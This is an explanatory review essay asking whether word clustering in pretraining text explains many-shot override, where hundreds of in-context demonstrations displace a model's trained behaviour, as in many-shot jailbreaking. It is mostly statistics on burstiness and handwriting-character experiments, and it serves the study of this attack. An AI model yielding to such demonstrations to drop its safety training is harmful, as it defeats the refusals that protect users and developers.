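# Burstiness in pretraining text and the override of trained behaviour by many in-context demonstrations

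## The question and the background it needs

In many-shot override, a language model stops following its trained behaviour and instead copies different behaviour shown in a long run of examples in its prompt. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer politely. A user then pastes in 200 exchanges in which ordinary questions, such as how to boil an egg, get correct but rude answers, and adds another ordinary question at the end. The model answers that question rudely too. Nobody has retrained the model, so it is polite again in a new conversation without those exchanges.

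Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) ran a real version of this test in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, with harmless questions and insulting replies. They were mainly concerned with a more serious case, many-shot jailbreaking, in which the prompt overrides a refusal instilled by safety training, such as a refusal to help with weapons. They use the same name for the insults, but a polite answer to a harmless question is not a refusal, so the wider term "override" is useful.

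Burstiness is the tendency of an item in a text to recur in clusters instead of being scattered randomly throughout at its overall frequency. A novel may go two hundred pages without the word "harpoon" and then use it forty times in a chapter. Some researchers think this clustering in training text is part of the reason language models can pick up a pattern from a prompt at all. If they are right, it may also help explain why 200 rude exchanges in a prompt can override a model's training to be polite.

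### How a model predicts text

A language model works on tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Most common English words are a single token, but the German word "Trägheit" (inertia) takes three in an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The textbook's running example is the string "So long and thanks for", simplified to four possible next words: "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write any text, whether a polite reply or a rude one, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the string and predicts again.

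Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large text corpus. If the corpus continues "So long and thanks for" with "all", the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make "all" slightly more probable next time. Over billions of such corrections, the weights come to store a lot of information about the world, because a model cannot reliably complete a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* without some information linking the book to Virginia Woolf.

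A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than doing what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early model that, when asked to translate "The small dog" into French, produced "The small dog crossed the road." Later training, called post-training, turns such a model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised examples, each pairing an instruction with a good response. Developers may then take pairs of responses to the same prompt and train the model to favour the preferred response over the rejected one. For example, preferring a courteous answer to a sneering one would teach politeness, and the same method teaches refusals. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs, often follows.

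The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics and code, then trained on another 50 or 100 billion to prepare them for long inputs. The larger model took roughly 56 days to train, with about 47 spent on these stages and nine on post-training. The midtraining data already contained instructions, so the division between these stages and post-training is not perfectly clean. It still matters here because the clustering of words is mostly in the pretraining corpus, while an assistant's way of responding comes largely from post-training. A model's trained disposition is what it tends to do without any demonstrations, as a result of both pretraining and post-training.

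The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the summary Anthropic published alongside the paper, a window held around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, about the length of a long essay; by the spring of 2024 some held a million or more. If each of the 200 rude exchanges in the opening example ran to 50 tokens, they would total 10,000 tokens, too many for the older window but less than a sixth of the 65,000 that Olmo 3 accepts.

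Attention is the part of the network through which earlier tokens in the window influence the prediction at the current one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, take the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". To represent "it", the model draws heavily on "chicken" and "road", either of which the pronoun might refer to, and only lightly on the other words. In simplified form the output at position $i$ is a weighted sum,

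$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the list of numbers that represents token $j$, and the shares $\alpha_{ij}$, which add up to one, are larger for tokens that match the current one more closely. The network computes these shares afresh for every input, so a model whose trained weights stay fixed can still respond to material it has never met. A unit that performs this calculation is an attention head. The transformer, the standard architecture for language models, stacks many layers with several heads in each.

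### Demonstrations, and how to measure their effect

A demonstration, or shot, is one worked example of a task or behaviour placed in the prompt. For translation, it might be the English word "sea" followed by the French "mer"; in the politeness example, it is one question with its rude answer. Jurafsky and Martin advise using few demonstrations in ordinary prompts, because demonstrations mainly show the task and the format, and each further one helps less. Overriding a trained behaviour involves tens or hundreds of them.

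Counting rude replies reveals little when they are rare. A model that is rude once in ten thousand answers and one that is rude once in a thousand will usually both give no rude replies in a sample of fifty. Researchers therefore also compute the probability that the model gives to a particular rude reply, and report its negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of that probability. A lower NLL means the reply is more likely. With natural logarithms, "all" after "So long and thanks for" has an NLL of 0.82, and "that" has an NLL of 2.53. Over several tokens the probabilities multiply, so the NLLs add. If "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all", the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.34 and an NLL of 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08. If the probability of a rude sentence rose from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, its NLL would fall from 9.2 to 4.6, but a count of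 fifty replies could easily miss the change.

For a prompt with $n$ demonstrations, Anil and colleagues define the quantity as

$$\mathrm{NLL} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_n, a_n, q^*)\right].$$

Here $q_1, a_1$ to $q_n, a_n$ are the questions and answers in the demonstrations, $q^*$ is the final question, and $a^*$ is the undesired answer whose probability is measured. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many such prompts. Plotting this average against $n$ gives an override curve.

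The measure tracks only one wording of the rude answer, and a model can be rude in many other ways. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, therefore call it a proxy and also had other language models judge the replies their model wrote. They average the NLL over the tokens of the reply, because long answers tend to have higher NLLs than short ones just from containing more tokens.

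### Learning from the context and from the weights

In-context learning means using information in the prompt to do a task, without changing the model's weights. In-weights learning means answering from associations stored in the weights during training. Some recent work, such as *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), calls these contextual and parametric strategies and describes them as competing within a single model.

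A model can often get an answer from either its context or its weights. Suppose a prompt lists "sea: mer", "bread: pain" and "dog: chien", and then asks for "bread" again. The model can find the earlier entry and repeat "pain", or it can produce the French word from its weights. Both methods give the same answer, so an observer can't tell from the answer which one the model used. If the list also contains an invented pair, "dax: torm", and the prompt ends by asking for "dax", the model can get the answer only from the context.

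Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested this contrast with pictures of handwritten characters in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels and then a query character for the model to label. In a bursty training sequence the query's character had already appeared three times, and every character kept one fixed label throughout training, so the model could find the label in the context or recall it from its weights. Each test then removed one of these options. One used characters absent from training and assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random for each sequence, so the model could only use the context. The other used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the eight examples, so the model could only use its weights. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape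 In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) still uses this design, pairing a fixed-label task with one whose labels change in every sequence.

The politeness example is a context-memory conflict, in which the context supports one answer and the weights support another, so it fits neither the shared case nor the one-route case. The 200 exchanges favour rudeness, while the weights favour courtesy. A list that says "bread: chien" and then asks for "bread" creates the same kind of conflict. A model that can learn "dax: torm" from a prompt may still not follow the prompt when its stored associations favour a different answer. Chan and colleagues also tested for this by giving familiar characters new labels in the prompt. They describe the outcome as a measure of the model's "bias" towards one kind of learning, because neither answer is the correct one.

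### The inference in four premises

The argument from clustered text to override can be set out as follows.

1. Natural text is bursty.
2. Training on bursty data strengthens learning from context.
3. The same learning sets how fast demonstrations displace trained behaviour.
4. So corpus statistics affect how many demonstrations an override needs.

The first three have separate bodies of evidence, and the fourth is inferred from them. Nobody appears to have run the direct experiment, which would be to train otherwise identical models on corpora that differ only in how clustered their words are, give them the same post-training, and count how many demonstrations it takes to override each model's trained behaviour.

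Linguists and physicists have studied the first premise for its own sake, using several measures of how far a word's occurrences depart from an even spread. Chan and colleagues took the premise from that literature and combined it with the second, which is intuitive. Pretraining minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the next token, as the textbook chapter *Large Language Models* explains. In clustered text, recent words help predict what comes next, so a model that uses its context will achieve a lower loss than one that ignores it.

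Chan and colleagues worked with labelled pictures, but ordinary prose has no labels. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) adapts burstiness to text by splitting it into two quantities: repetition frequency, or how often a token recurs within a context, and reliability, or how often the recurrence is followed by the same token as before. In an essay on Virginia Woolf, "Virginia" recurs often and "Woolf" nearly always comes next. Induction heads are attention heads that exploit such pairs by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the predicted probability of the token that followed it. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) develop a broader theory in which the coverage of the pretraining distribution and the weight of its tails, meaning its rare cases, govern what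 a model can learn from a prompt.

The third premise began as a hypothesis by Anil and colleagues that many-shot jailbreaking and everyday in-context learning rest on similar mechanisms. Anthropic goes a little further in its summary, saying the attack "can be seen as a special case of in-context learning". The number of demonstrations needed depends both on how fast the model learns from them and on how far it starts from the behaviour they show. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) raises the possibility that post-training merely lowers the prior weight on an unwanted behaviour and leaves the knowledge of how to perform it intact. If so, two models that learn equally fast from their prompts could still need very different numbers of rude exchanges to become rude, because one was trained more heavily to be courteous.

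The argument depends mostly on the word "same" in the third premise. A bursty corpus repeats particular words, so a model trained on it learns most directly to expect those words again. The rude exchanges repeat a manner of answering, and need not share any insult or even a topic. A model could become very good at copying repeated words without becoming any quicker to adopt a repeated manner. *Contrast Matters* (2026) partly closes this gap by replacing exact recurrence with degrees of similarity between the examples in a context and the item the model has to predict, though it is about tasks rather than trained manners.

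The fourth premise is also ambiguous. If all natural text is bursty, the first three premises might explain why models trained on it are open to override in general, but not why one model's trained behaviour is overridden after 50 demonstrations and another's after 200. Burstiness could explain that difference only if clustering varies enough between corpora for its effect to persist through post-training. This stronger claim needs separate evidence.

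## How burstiness and repetition in text are measured

To test whether a word comes in clusters, researchers usually compare its spacing with a baseline in which the word has the same small chance of appearing at every position, whatever came before. Zanette (2012), in *Statistical Patterns in Written Language*, counts 13,763 uses of "the" among the 363,128 words of Charles Dickens's *David Copperfield*. Under this baseline, each position would have a 3.8% chance of being "the", and consecutive uses would be about 26 words apart on average. Distances would vary by chance, but only about 2% would exceed 100 words.

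Call the distance from one occurrence to the next the gap, $\tau$. If the word occurs at a constant rate $\mu$, the gaps follow an exponential distribution,

$$f(\tau) = \mu e^{-\mu\tau},$$

in which the mean and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) both equal $1/\mu$. The share of gaps longer than $\tau$ is $e^{-\mu\tau}$. Statisticians call such a series of occurrences a Poisson process. It has no memory: a reader who has just met the word is no more and no less likely to meet it in the next sentence than a reader who last saw it fifty pages ago. To get this baseline from a real text, researchers often shuffle its words, which keeps every word's frequency and breaks up the clusters.

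### The lengths of the gaps

The gaps between uses of a word in real text look different. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond word frequency*, measured them in talk.origins, an internet discussion group about evolution and creationism whose members wrote about 200 million words between 1986 and 2008. In that group, "theory" and "also" each occur once every 820 words on average, but "theory" occurs in clusters separated by long gaps, while "also" is spread much more evenly.

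Altmann and colleagues found that one formula, the stretched exponential, fits both words. The share of gaps longer than $\tau$ is

$$F(\tau) = e^{-a\tau^{\beta}}, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

The word's average gap fixes $a$, so only $\beta$ is free. At $\beta = 1$ the formula reduces to the exponential baseline. As $\beta$ falls, very short and very long gaps become more common and gaps near the average become rarer. The fitted values are 0.85 for "also" and 0.46 for "theory". The table shows what these values imply for gaps under a tenth of the average and gaps over five times the average.

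| Word with an average gap of 820 | Gaps under 82 words | Gaps over 4,100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement ($\beta = 1$) | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| "also" ($\beta = 0.85$) | 14% | 1.5% |
| "theory" ($\beta = 0.46$) | 40% | 4.4% |

The same law can be rewritten as the chance of meeting the word at a distance $t$ from its last use, given that it has not come up since:

$$m(t) = a\beta\, t^{-(1-\beta)}.$$

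The chance that a randomly placed word appears next stays constant, however long ago it was last used. For "theory", the chance is about 3.5 times as high 100 words after the last use as 1,000 words after, and for "also" it is only 1.4 times as high. This version of the measure is the most directly relevant to language models because it gives how much a recent occurrence should raise the predicted probability of another.

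Altmann and colleagues fitted the curve to all 2,128 words that occurred more than 10,000 times in the group. The values of $\beta$ ran from about 0.2 to 0.9, so nearly every word clusters to some degree. Linguists had already noticed that names and common nouns cluster more than function words such as "the" and "if", but this division misses large differences among content words in the talk.origins data. Many verbs and adverbs, such as "try" and "certainly", have values around 0.8. Words of similar frequency that relate to what the group argued about, such as "design", "selection" and "intelligent", cluster more, with values of 0.4 or less.

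The paper therefore sorts words into four classes by how abstract their role in a sentence is. From least to most abstract, these are names such as "Darwin" and "Africa", predicates such as "blue" and "die", words like "believe" and "everyone", and operators such as "hence" and "supposedly". Burstiness falls from each class to the next. In 103 of 116 pairs matched for frequency, a verb of the "believe" kind was less bursty than a noun. Class explained 32% of the variation in $\beta$, and frequency explained 26%. The proposed explanation is that an abstract word stays usable when the topic changes. A writer can use "supposedly" when discussing fossils or scripture, but has few uses for "Darwin" when discussing the weather.

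The formula treats each gap as independent of the one before, but in the data short gaps are slightly more likely to follow short ones. It also applies only to distances beyond roughly 50 words, because grammar and sentence structure dominate at shorter distances. Some experiments on language models use contexts of only 64 tokens, where most recurrences are too close together for the formula to apply. A prompt with 200 exchanges and 10,000 tokens is long enough to contain the topical clusters that the formula describes.

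### One number from the mean and the spread

Fitting a curve takes many occurrences. A simpler index, the burstiness parameter $B$, needs only the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the gaps (here $\mu$ is an average gap, no longer a rate). Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, credit it to the physicists Kwang-Il Goh and Albert-László Barabási and give it as

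$$B = \frac{\sigma - \mu}{\sigma + \mu}.$$

When the gaps are perfectly regular, $\sigma$ is zero and $B$ is −1. When placement is random, $\sigma$ equals $\mu$ and $B$ is 0. As the gaps become more uneven, $B$ approaches 1.

Take a word with five gaps of 100, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The standard deviation is zero, so $B = -1$. Now let the gaps be 2, 3, 2, 3 and 490. The mean is still 100, so the word is exactly as frequent as before, but the standard deviation is 195 and

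$$B = \frac{195 - 100}{195 + 100} \approx 0.32.$$

That looks like a modest score for a word that crowds nearly all its uses into ten positions and then disappears for 490. The reason is the small number of gaps. Kim and Jo show that with $n$ gaps the ratio $r = \sigma/\mu$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$. With five gaps the ceiling on $B$ is one third, so the example has almost reached it. Random placement also scores below zero in small samples, at about −0.10 for five gaps. They propose a corrected index,

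$$A_n = \frac{r - r_0}{\left(1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{n+1}}\right) r + r_0}, \qquad r_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n+1}},$$

where $r_0$ is the ratio that random placement would give. The index puts the random case at 0 and the ceiling at 1 for any $n$. The example then scores 0.97. Most words in a corpus are rare, so anyone who compares raw $B$ values between common and rare words is partly comparing their frequencies.

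Neither index depends on the order of the gaps. Suppose one word has gaps of 2, 2, 2, 2, 198, 198, 198, 198, and another has the same gaps in alternating order. Both have a $B$ of about −0.01, which is close to random, even though the first word's early uses are close together and the second word appears in pairs. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024), a review of the field, therefore lists $B$ beside a memory coefficient, which is the correlation between each gap and the next. The coefficient is 0.75 for the first word and −1 for the second.

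Measured burstiness also depends on the unit counted. Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, measured the gaps between repeats of the same letter in *David Copperfield* and a Hungarian novel. Letters scored about zero on a related index that is also zero for random placement, and they showed almost no memory, meaning correlation between the lengths of consecutive gaps. So a text can be bursty in its words but not in its letters. A language model's tokens lie between the two, and a token that is a whole name will cluster far more than one that is a common word-ending.

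*Maximum entropy temporal networks* (2025), which deals with events in networks, separates two causes of clustering. The rate of events may change over time, as when a novelist turns to whaling for a chapter and "harpoon" becomes common throughout it. Or each event may make another more likely, as when one speaker's use of a word prompts the next speaker to repeat it. Both causes give broad gap distributions and a positive $B$, so $B$ alone cannot be used to tell why a word clusters. The difference matters less than it may seem for predicting the next word, because a reader who does not know in advance which chapter is about whaling can still learn it from the first "harpoon" and expect the word to recur.

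### The chance of a second mention

Measuring the gaps between a word's occurrences requires a long continuous text, but much of the writing in a corpus comes as short separate documents. For these, one can measure how often a word that appears once appears again. Church (2000) did this for Associated Press newswire stories in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*. If words were independent and a story had probability $p$ of mentioning Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama in the 1980s, the chance of two mentions would be about $p^2$. Church found that it was closer to $p/2$ than to $p^2$. Over the stories of 1990 and 1991, $p$ averaged about 0.006, so $p^2$ would be 0.000036, but the chance of two mentions was about $0.75p$, or 0.0045, which is over a hundred times higher.

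Church's first method was to cut each story in half. Of the 1,143 stories from 1990 with "hostages" in the first half, 638 had it in the second half too, which is 56%. Of the 77,344 stories without it in the first half, only 0.7% had it in the second. The word's overall rate in second halves was 1.5%. Church calls the rise from 1.5% to 56% positive adaptation. A second method needs no cutting:

$$P(\text{two or more} \mid \text{one or more}) \approx \frac{D_2}{D_1},$$

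where $D_1$ counts the stories that use the word at all and $D_2$ those that use it at least twice. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, small beside effects that often run to a factor of a hundred or more.

A word's frequency determines the chance of its first mention but barely affects the chance of a second. In the 1990 stories, "Kennedy" and "except" had similar chances of appearing in the second half, at 1.2% and 1.6%. After an appearance in the first half, the chance rose to 27% for "Kennedy" but only 4.9% for "except". "Aristide", the surname of a Haitian president, was about a hundred times rarer than "John", yet once it had appeared it came back 90% of the time, against 18% for "John". Words that adapted strongly in one year's news tended to in other years too. Church's results agree with those from talk.origins, although the text and method were different. In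 both, a word's meaning is a better predictor of its clustering than its frequency is.

### Models that build the clustering in

The independence assumption fails for ordinary words too. Church counted "said" in the 500 documents of the Brown Corpus, a standard sample of American English. Many news reports and stories use it more than 15 times, while academic articles may not use it at all. If "said" occurred at a constant rate $\lambda$ per document, the number of uses $k$ would follow a Poisson distribution, $P(k) = e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$, but the real counts are spread much more widely than that.

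A Poisson mixture repairs this by letting the rate differ between documents:

$$P(k) = \int_0^\infty \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}\, g(\lambda)\, d\lambda,$$

where $g(\lambda)$ describes how the rates vary. Yamamoto and Sadamitsu (2005), in *Dirichlet Mixtures in Text Modeling*, list genre, topic, author and expected readership among the causes of that variation. Suppose a word averages one use per document. With a single Poisson rate, 63% of documents contain it, and 42% of those contain it twice or more. If instead one document in ten has a rate of 10 and the rest have a rate of zero, only 10% of documents contain the word, but practically all of those contain it again. The average is the same in both cases. And within any one document the uses are independent, so the second mention becomes likely only because the first one shows what sort of document this is.

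The Dirichlet compound multinomial extends this idea to the whole vocabulary at once. Madsen, Kauchak and Elkan (2005), in *Modeling Word Burstiness Using the Dirichlet Distribution*, imagine each document as the product of two draws. The first picks a set of word probabilities for that document from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over such sets. The second picks the words, using those probabilities. Averaging over all the sets that the first draw could have picked gives the probability of a document with word counts $x_w$ and length $n$:

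$$p(x \mid \alpha) = \frac{n!}{\prod_w x_w!}\,\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\Gamma(n + \alpha_0)} \prod_w \frac{\Gamma(x_w + \alpha_w)}{\Gamma(\alpha_w)}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_w \alpha_w.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Each word $w$ has a parameter $\alpha_w$. These parameters sum to $\alpha_0$, the concentration parameter, which sets how bursty the documents are. A word's overall share of the text is $\alpha_w/\alpha_0$.

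Its effect is easier to see in the prediction for the next word. After $n$ words, of which $x_w$ were the word $w$, the model implies

$$P(\text{next word is } w) = \frac{x_w + \alpha_w}{n + \alpha_0}.$$

If a document opens with a word that makes up one in a thousand of all words, the chance that the second word is the same depends on the concentration $\alpha_0$. If $\alpha_0$ is 1,000, then $\alpha_w$ is 1 and the chance is 2/1,001, or about 1 in 500. If $\alpha_0$ is 10, then $\alpha_w$ is 0.01 and the chance is 1.01/11, or about 1 in 11. A smaller concentration therefore means burstier text. As the concentration grows without limit, the model approaches an ordinary multinomial, in which every document draws on the same fixed word probabilities.

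Madsen and colleagues compared the multinomial with the Dirichlet version on messages from 20 internet newsgroups, using perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per word. Lower perplexity is better. The multinomial scored 5,311 and the Dirichlet version 2,609, a difference of 0.71 in average NLL per word. Removing the 500 most common words beforehand probably widened the gap between the models. Madsen and colleagues also found that, in a collection of company web pages, a multinomial described the 500 most common words well but failed on the other 55,000 or so.

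All of that gain came from a single extra parameter, but relying on one parameter is also the model's main weakness. Two equally common words must have the same $\alpha_w$ and so the same predicted burstiness, which means the model cannot represent the difference in burstiness between "Kennedy" and "except". The model also ignores word order, so a document with ten uses of "harpoon" in one paragraph has the same probability as one with the ten spread over a hundred pages.

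### Measures for training sequences

A language model trains on sequences of fixed length, often made by joining several documents end to end. Researchers have mostly measured the burstiness of these sequences with simpler statistics than the ones above. Chan and colleagues labelled each of their sequences of handwritten characters as bursty or not.

For ordinary text, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, use the Zipf coefficient within a sequence. Rank the tokens of a sequence from most to least frequent, and let $f(r)$ be the number of times the token of rank $r$ occurs. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the exponent in

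$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}.$$

This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameters. A lower value counts as burstier because repeating topical words makes the curve flatter. In a sequence made of unrelated fragments, a few function words occur often and most other words only once or twice, so the curve drops steeply. If the sequence keeps to one topic, words such as "whale" and "ship" recur, which raises the counts in the middle of the ranking. Using two ranks alone, a top token with 64 uses and a tenth-ranked token with 4 give an exponent of 1.2, while a tenth-ranked token with 8 uses lowers it to 0.9.

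The coefficient is a rough measure of burstiness. Shuffling the tokens within a sequence leaves it unchanged, so it cannot detect clusters smaller than the sequence. A word with a burst so large that it becomes the most frequent would make the curve steeper and the text look less bursty. The coefficient also depends on sequence length. For randomly combined documents, Zhao and colleagues report 2.12 in sequences of 2,048 tokens and 1.98 in sequences of 8,192, so only sequences of equal length can be fairly compared.

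*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* instead counts repeated tokens and repeated pairs of neighbouring tokens. For a sequence $s$ of $|s|$ tokens, in which token $w$ occurs $c(w)$ times and pair $b$ occurs $c(b)$ times,

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,\,0),$$

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sum_b \max(c(b)-1,\,0)}{\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,\,0)}.$$

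The paper's example is the sequence A B C D E F A B E F. Four of its ten tokens (the second A, B, E and F) have occurred before, so the repetition frequency is 0.4. The pairs A B and E F each occur twice, so two of the four repeated tokens are followed by the same token as before, and the reliability is 0.5. Frequency measures how often a model could copy from earlier in the context, and reliability measures how often copying would give the right answer.

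Both quantities measure copying more precisely than Chan and colleagues' yes-or-no label, but frequency is not strictly a measure of clustering, because it has no random baseline. If "the" occurred at random at its *David Copperfield* rate, it would still recur in most stretches of 64 words and would by itself add about 0.024 to the repetition frequency, so common words score highly even without bursts. Isolating the clustering would require subtracting the score of the same text with its words shuffled across the whole corpus. Shuffling within each sequence would not work, because it lowers only the reliability and leaves the frequency unchanged.

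Tokenisation also affects the count. A word such as "Trägheit", which takes three tokens, contributes two repeated pairs each time it reappears, even if its neighbours are new. Some of the reliability in real training data therefore comes only from long words being split into the same tokens each time.

### Skewed frequencies, duplicates and AI detectors

Burstiness is distinct from the skewed distribution of word frequencies known as Zipf's law, by which a few words are very common and most are rare. Shuffling all the words of *David Copperfield* would remove its clusters but leave every word's frequency unchanged. Conversely, a text with 1,000 different words, each used exactly ten times and only within a single paragraph, would be extremely bursty but have no skew. In talk.origins, "theory" and "also" have matching frequencies but different gaps between occurrences. The Zipf coefficient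 of a whole corpus therefore doesn't indicate how bursty it is, although the coefficient within a sequence does.

Duplicate documents make words more common in a corpus, but they add local repetition only when the copies fall close together. If 500 websites carry the same recipe, which mentions saffron once, and the copies lie far apart, "saffron" still appears only once on each page. When two copies land in the same training sequence, their words repeat within it. A passage of 50 different tokens followed by its own copy has a repetition frequency of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.98, higher than natural prose would reach. Zhao and colleagues point out that duplication can raise measured burstiness this way, so a high score may come from copied text rather than from a sustained topic.

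In tools for detecting AI-written text, such as GPTZero, "burstiness" has an unrelated meaning. It is how much the sentences of a document vary, mainly in how predictable they are to a language model and sometimes also in length. An essay that alternates between long, surprising sentences and short, plain ones is bursty in this sense even if every word in it is evenly spread. A list of equally predictable sentences about harpoons would score low, although the word "harpoon" is densely clustered there. When such a tool rates model-written text as less bursty, the rating therefore doesn't show whether the text has more or fewer clusters of words.

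### How different kinds of text compare

Amancio, Altmann and colleagues (2013), in *Probing the statistical properties of unknown texts*, found clustering in every kind of human writing they examined. They averaged $\sigma/\mu$, the ratio from which $B$ is derived, over the words of each text and divided by the average for shuffled copies. The result was 1.29 for 15 English books, 1.27 for 15 Portuguese books and 1.30 for the New Testament in 15 languages. In every text, the difference from the shuffled copies was too large for chance to explain. If random placement has a ratio of 1, these figures correspond to a $B$ of roughly 0.12 to 0.13, an average that includes many words that hardly cluster.

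Those averages are very similar, but individual texts differ more. The standard deviation among the English books was 0.14, twice that among the translations of the New Testament, which suggests that subject and style can matter more than language. The Portuguese books varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Altmann and colleagues also found the stretched exponential in *War and Peace*, a Portuguese documentary novel, a Linux discussion group and Isaac Newton's *Principia*. The *Principia* had the lowest values of $\beta$, and so the strongest clustering, because it has many technical terms, such as "diameter", which has a $\beta$ of 0.40. A corpus heavy in scientific writing is therefore probably burstier than one made up of novels, though none of these studies measured whole pretraining corpora this way.

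There is less evidence for dialogue. The three televised debates between Barack Obama and John McCain in 2008 follow the same curve, with a $\beta$ of 0.61 for "would", but they contain only about 50,000 words, enough to fit the curve for 78 different words. The discussion groups are far larger and closer to conversation, although their members wrote at length and often on a fixed topic.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* measures repetition in the English part of CC100, a large collection of web pages. More than 95% of stretches of 16 tokens or fewer contain no repeated pair, whereas nearly all stretches of 1,024 tokens contain at least one, which gives a model something to copy. Frequency and reliability both rise as the context grows, though reliability levels off. The amount of repetition in a corpus therefore depends on the context length at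 which it is measured.

Computer code should score high on most of these measures, since a variable name may occur thirty times in one function and nowhere else. Zhao and colleagues' corpus included GitHub code, web pages, books and Wikipedia, but they report coefficients only for the mixture. The figures for books, newswire and discussion groups come from human writing that predates modern language models. They may not hold for recent corpora with a large share of model-written text, where words could cluster more or less strongly.

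## How bursty training data shifts models towards learning from context

The first evidence that bursty training data strengthen learning from context came from models trained on pictures of handwritten characters. In natural text, clustering is entangled with grammar, topic and word frequency, but with pictures Chan and colleagues could vary the amount of clustering and keep everything else fixed.

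### The handwriting experiments

The training data came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, with 20 handwritten examples of each. The model was a transformer with 12 layers and about 830,000 parameters, which is tiny compared with language models. Each sequence held eight labelled characters and a query. In bursty sequences, the query's character and one other character each appeared three times among the eight, so the model couldn't succeed just by giving the most common label. In non-bursty sequences, the eight characters were drawn at random from 1,600, so they included the query's character only about 0.5% of the time and the context almost never helped.

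Models trained on a larger share of bursty sequences did better on the in-context test, which uses unfamiliar characters labelled 0 and 1. They did worse on the in-weights test, which uses familiar characters that the context does not show. Some models relied on the context early in training and more on their weights later.

Bursty training data also had to include many characters for models to learn well from context. With 90% of sequences bursty, models trained on 100 characters learned poorly from context, and they did better as the number of characters rose to 1,600. This was partly because each character appeared less often, but even after the same number of appearances per character, the model trained on 1,600 had memorised far less. Rotating and flipping the images raised the number of characters to 12,800 and improved learning from context further, though a few shapes ended up with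 more than one label because some characters look the same when flipped.

Chan and colleagues also gave characters several labels. For each sequence, they picked one of a character's labels at random and used it throughout, much as "bank" usually keeps one meaning through a document. This strengthened learning from the context, as did using more varied examples of each character, from a single fixed picture, to copies with added noise, to the full 20 drawings. The effect of variety surprised them because variety also makes a character harder to recognise in the context, but it hurt memorising more.

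Only the share of bursty sequences changes how often the context contains the answer. The number of characters, the extra labels and the variety mostly make memorising harder. Burstiness therefore only partly explains in-context learning, since the difficulty of storing everything in the weights also contributes. Architecture matters too. Recurrent networks of similar size, which read a sequence step by step without attention, never did better than chance on the in-context test after training on the same data.

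In all these runs every character was equally common, and no model kept scoring well on both tests. Chan and colleagues then gave the character of rank $r$ a probability proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, using 12,800 characters and keeping the bursty share at 90%. At $\alpha = 0$ the model learned from the context and memorised nothing. At $\alpha = 1$ the ten most common characters make up about 29% of all draws. The model memorised those ten but never the rarer ones, and it still learned unfamiliar characters from the context. Learning from the context declined as the skew increased further. At $\alpha = 3$, three characters make up 97% of the data.

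Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and warn that the best exponent may change with the training regime.

### Familiar characters with new labels

The nearest equivalent to an override in these experiments is the test that gives familiar characters new labels. For example, a model might see four examples of a character that was labelled 847 throughout training, now labelled 0, and four of another familiar character labelled 1. It then has to label the first character. If old associations got in the way, models should do worse on this test than on unfamiliar characters. Chan and colleagues found almost the same pattern of results for both, with slightly higher accuracy on the familiar characters.

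The scoring makes it less impressive that four examples seemed to displace a label the model had seen all through training. Accuracy depended only on whether the model rated 0 above 1, so the trained label, 847, could not be counted as its answer. A model that gave 847 a probability of 90%, 0 a probability of 6% and 1 a probability of 4% would have counted as correct. The models that learned best from the context had also memorised least, so there was often little training to override.

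Models trained at $\alpha = 1$ are a better comparison, because they had memorised the common characters. They did very well on the in-context test when Chan and colleagues scored only the labels 0 and 1. They did relatively worse when every possible label was scored, because they were less likely to give a label from the context at all. They could use the context correctly and still give a label that wasn't in it. Pasting 200 rude exchanges into a prompt is like the second test, since the model is free to write anything.

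### A race between two solutions

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, suggests why more learning from context should mean less learning in the weights, and vice versa. The two may develop separately and at different speeds. Whichever first brings the training loss close to zero leaves the other with almost no errors to learn from.

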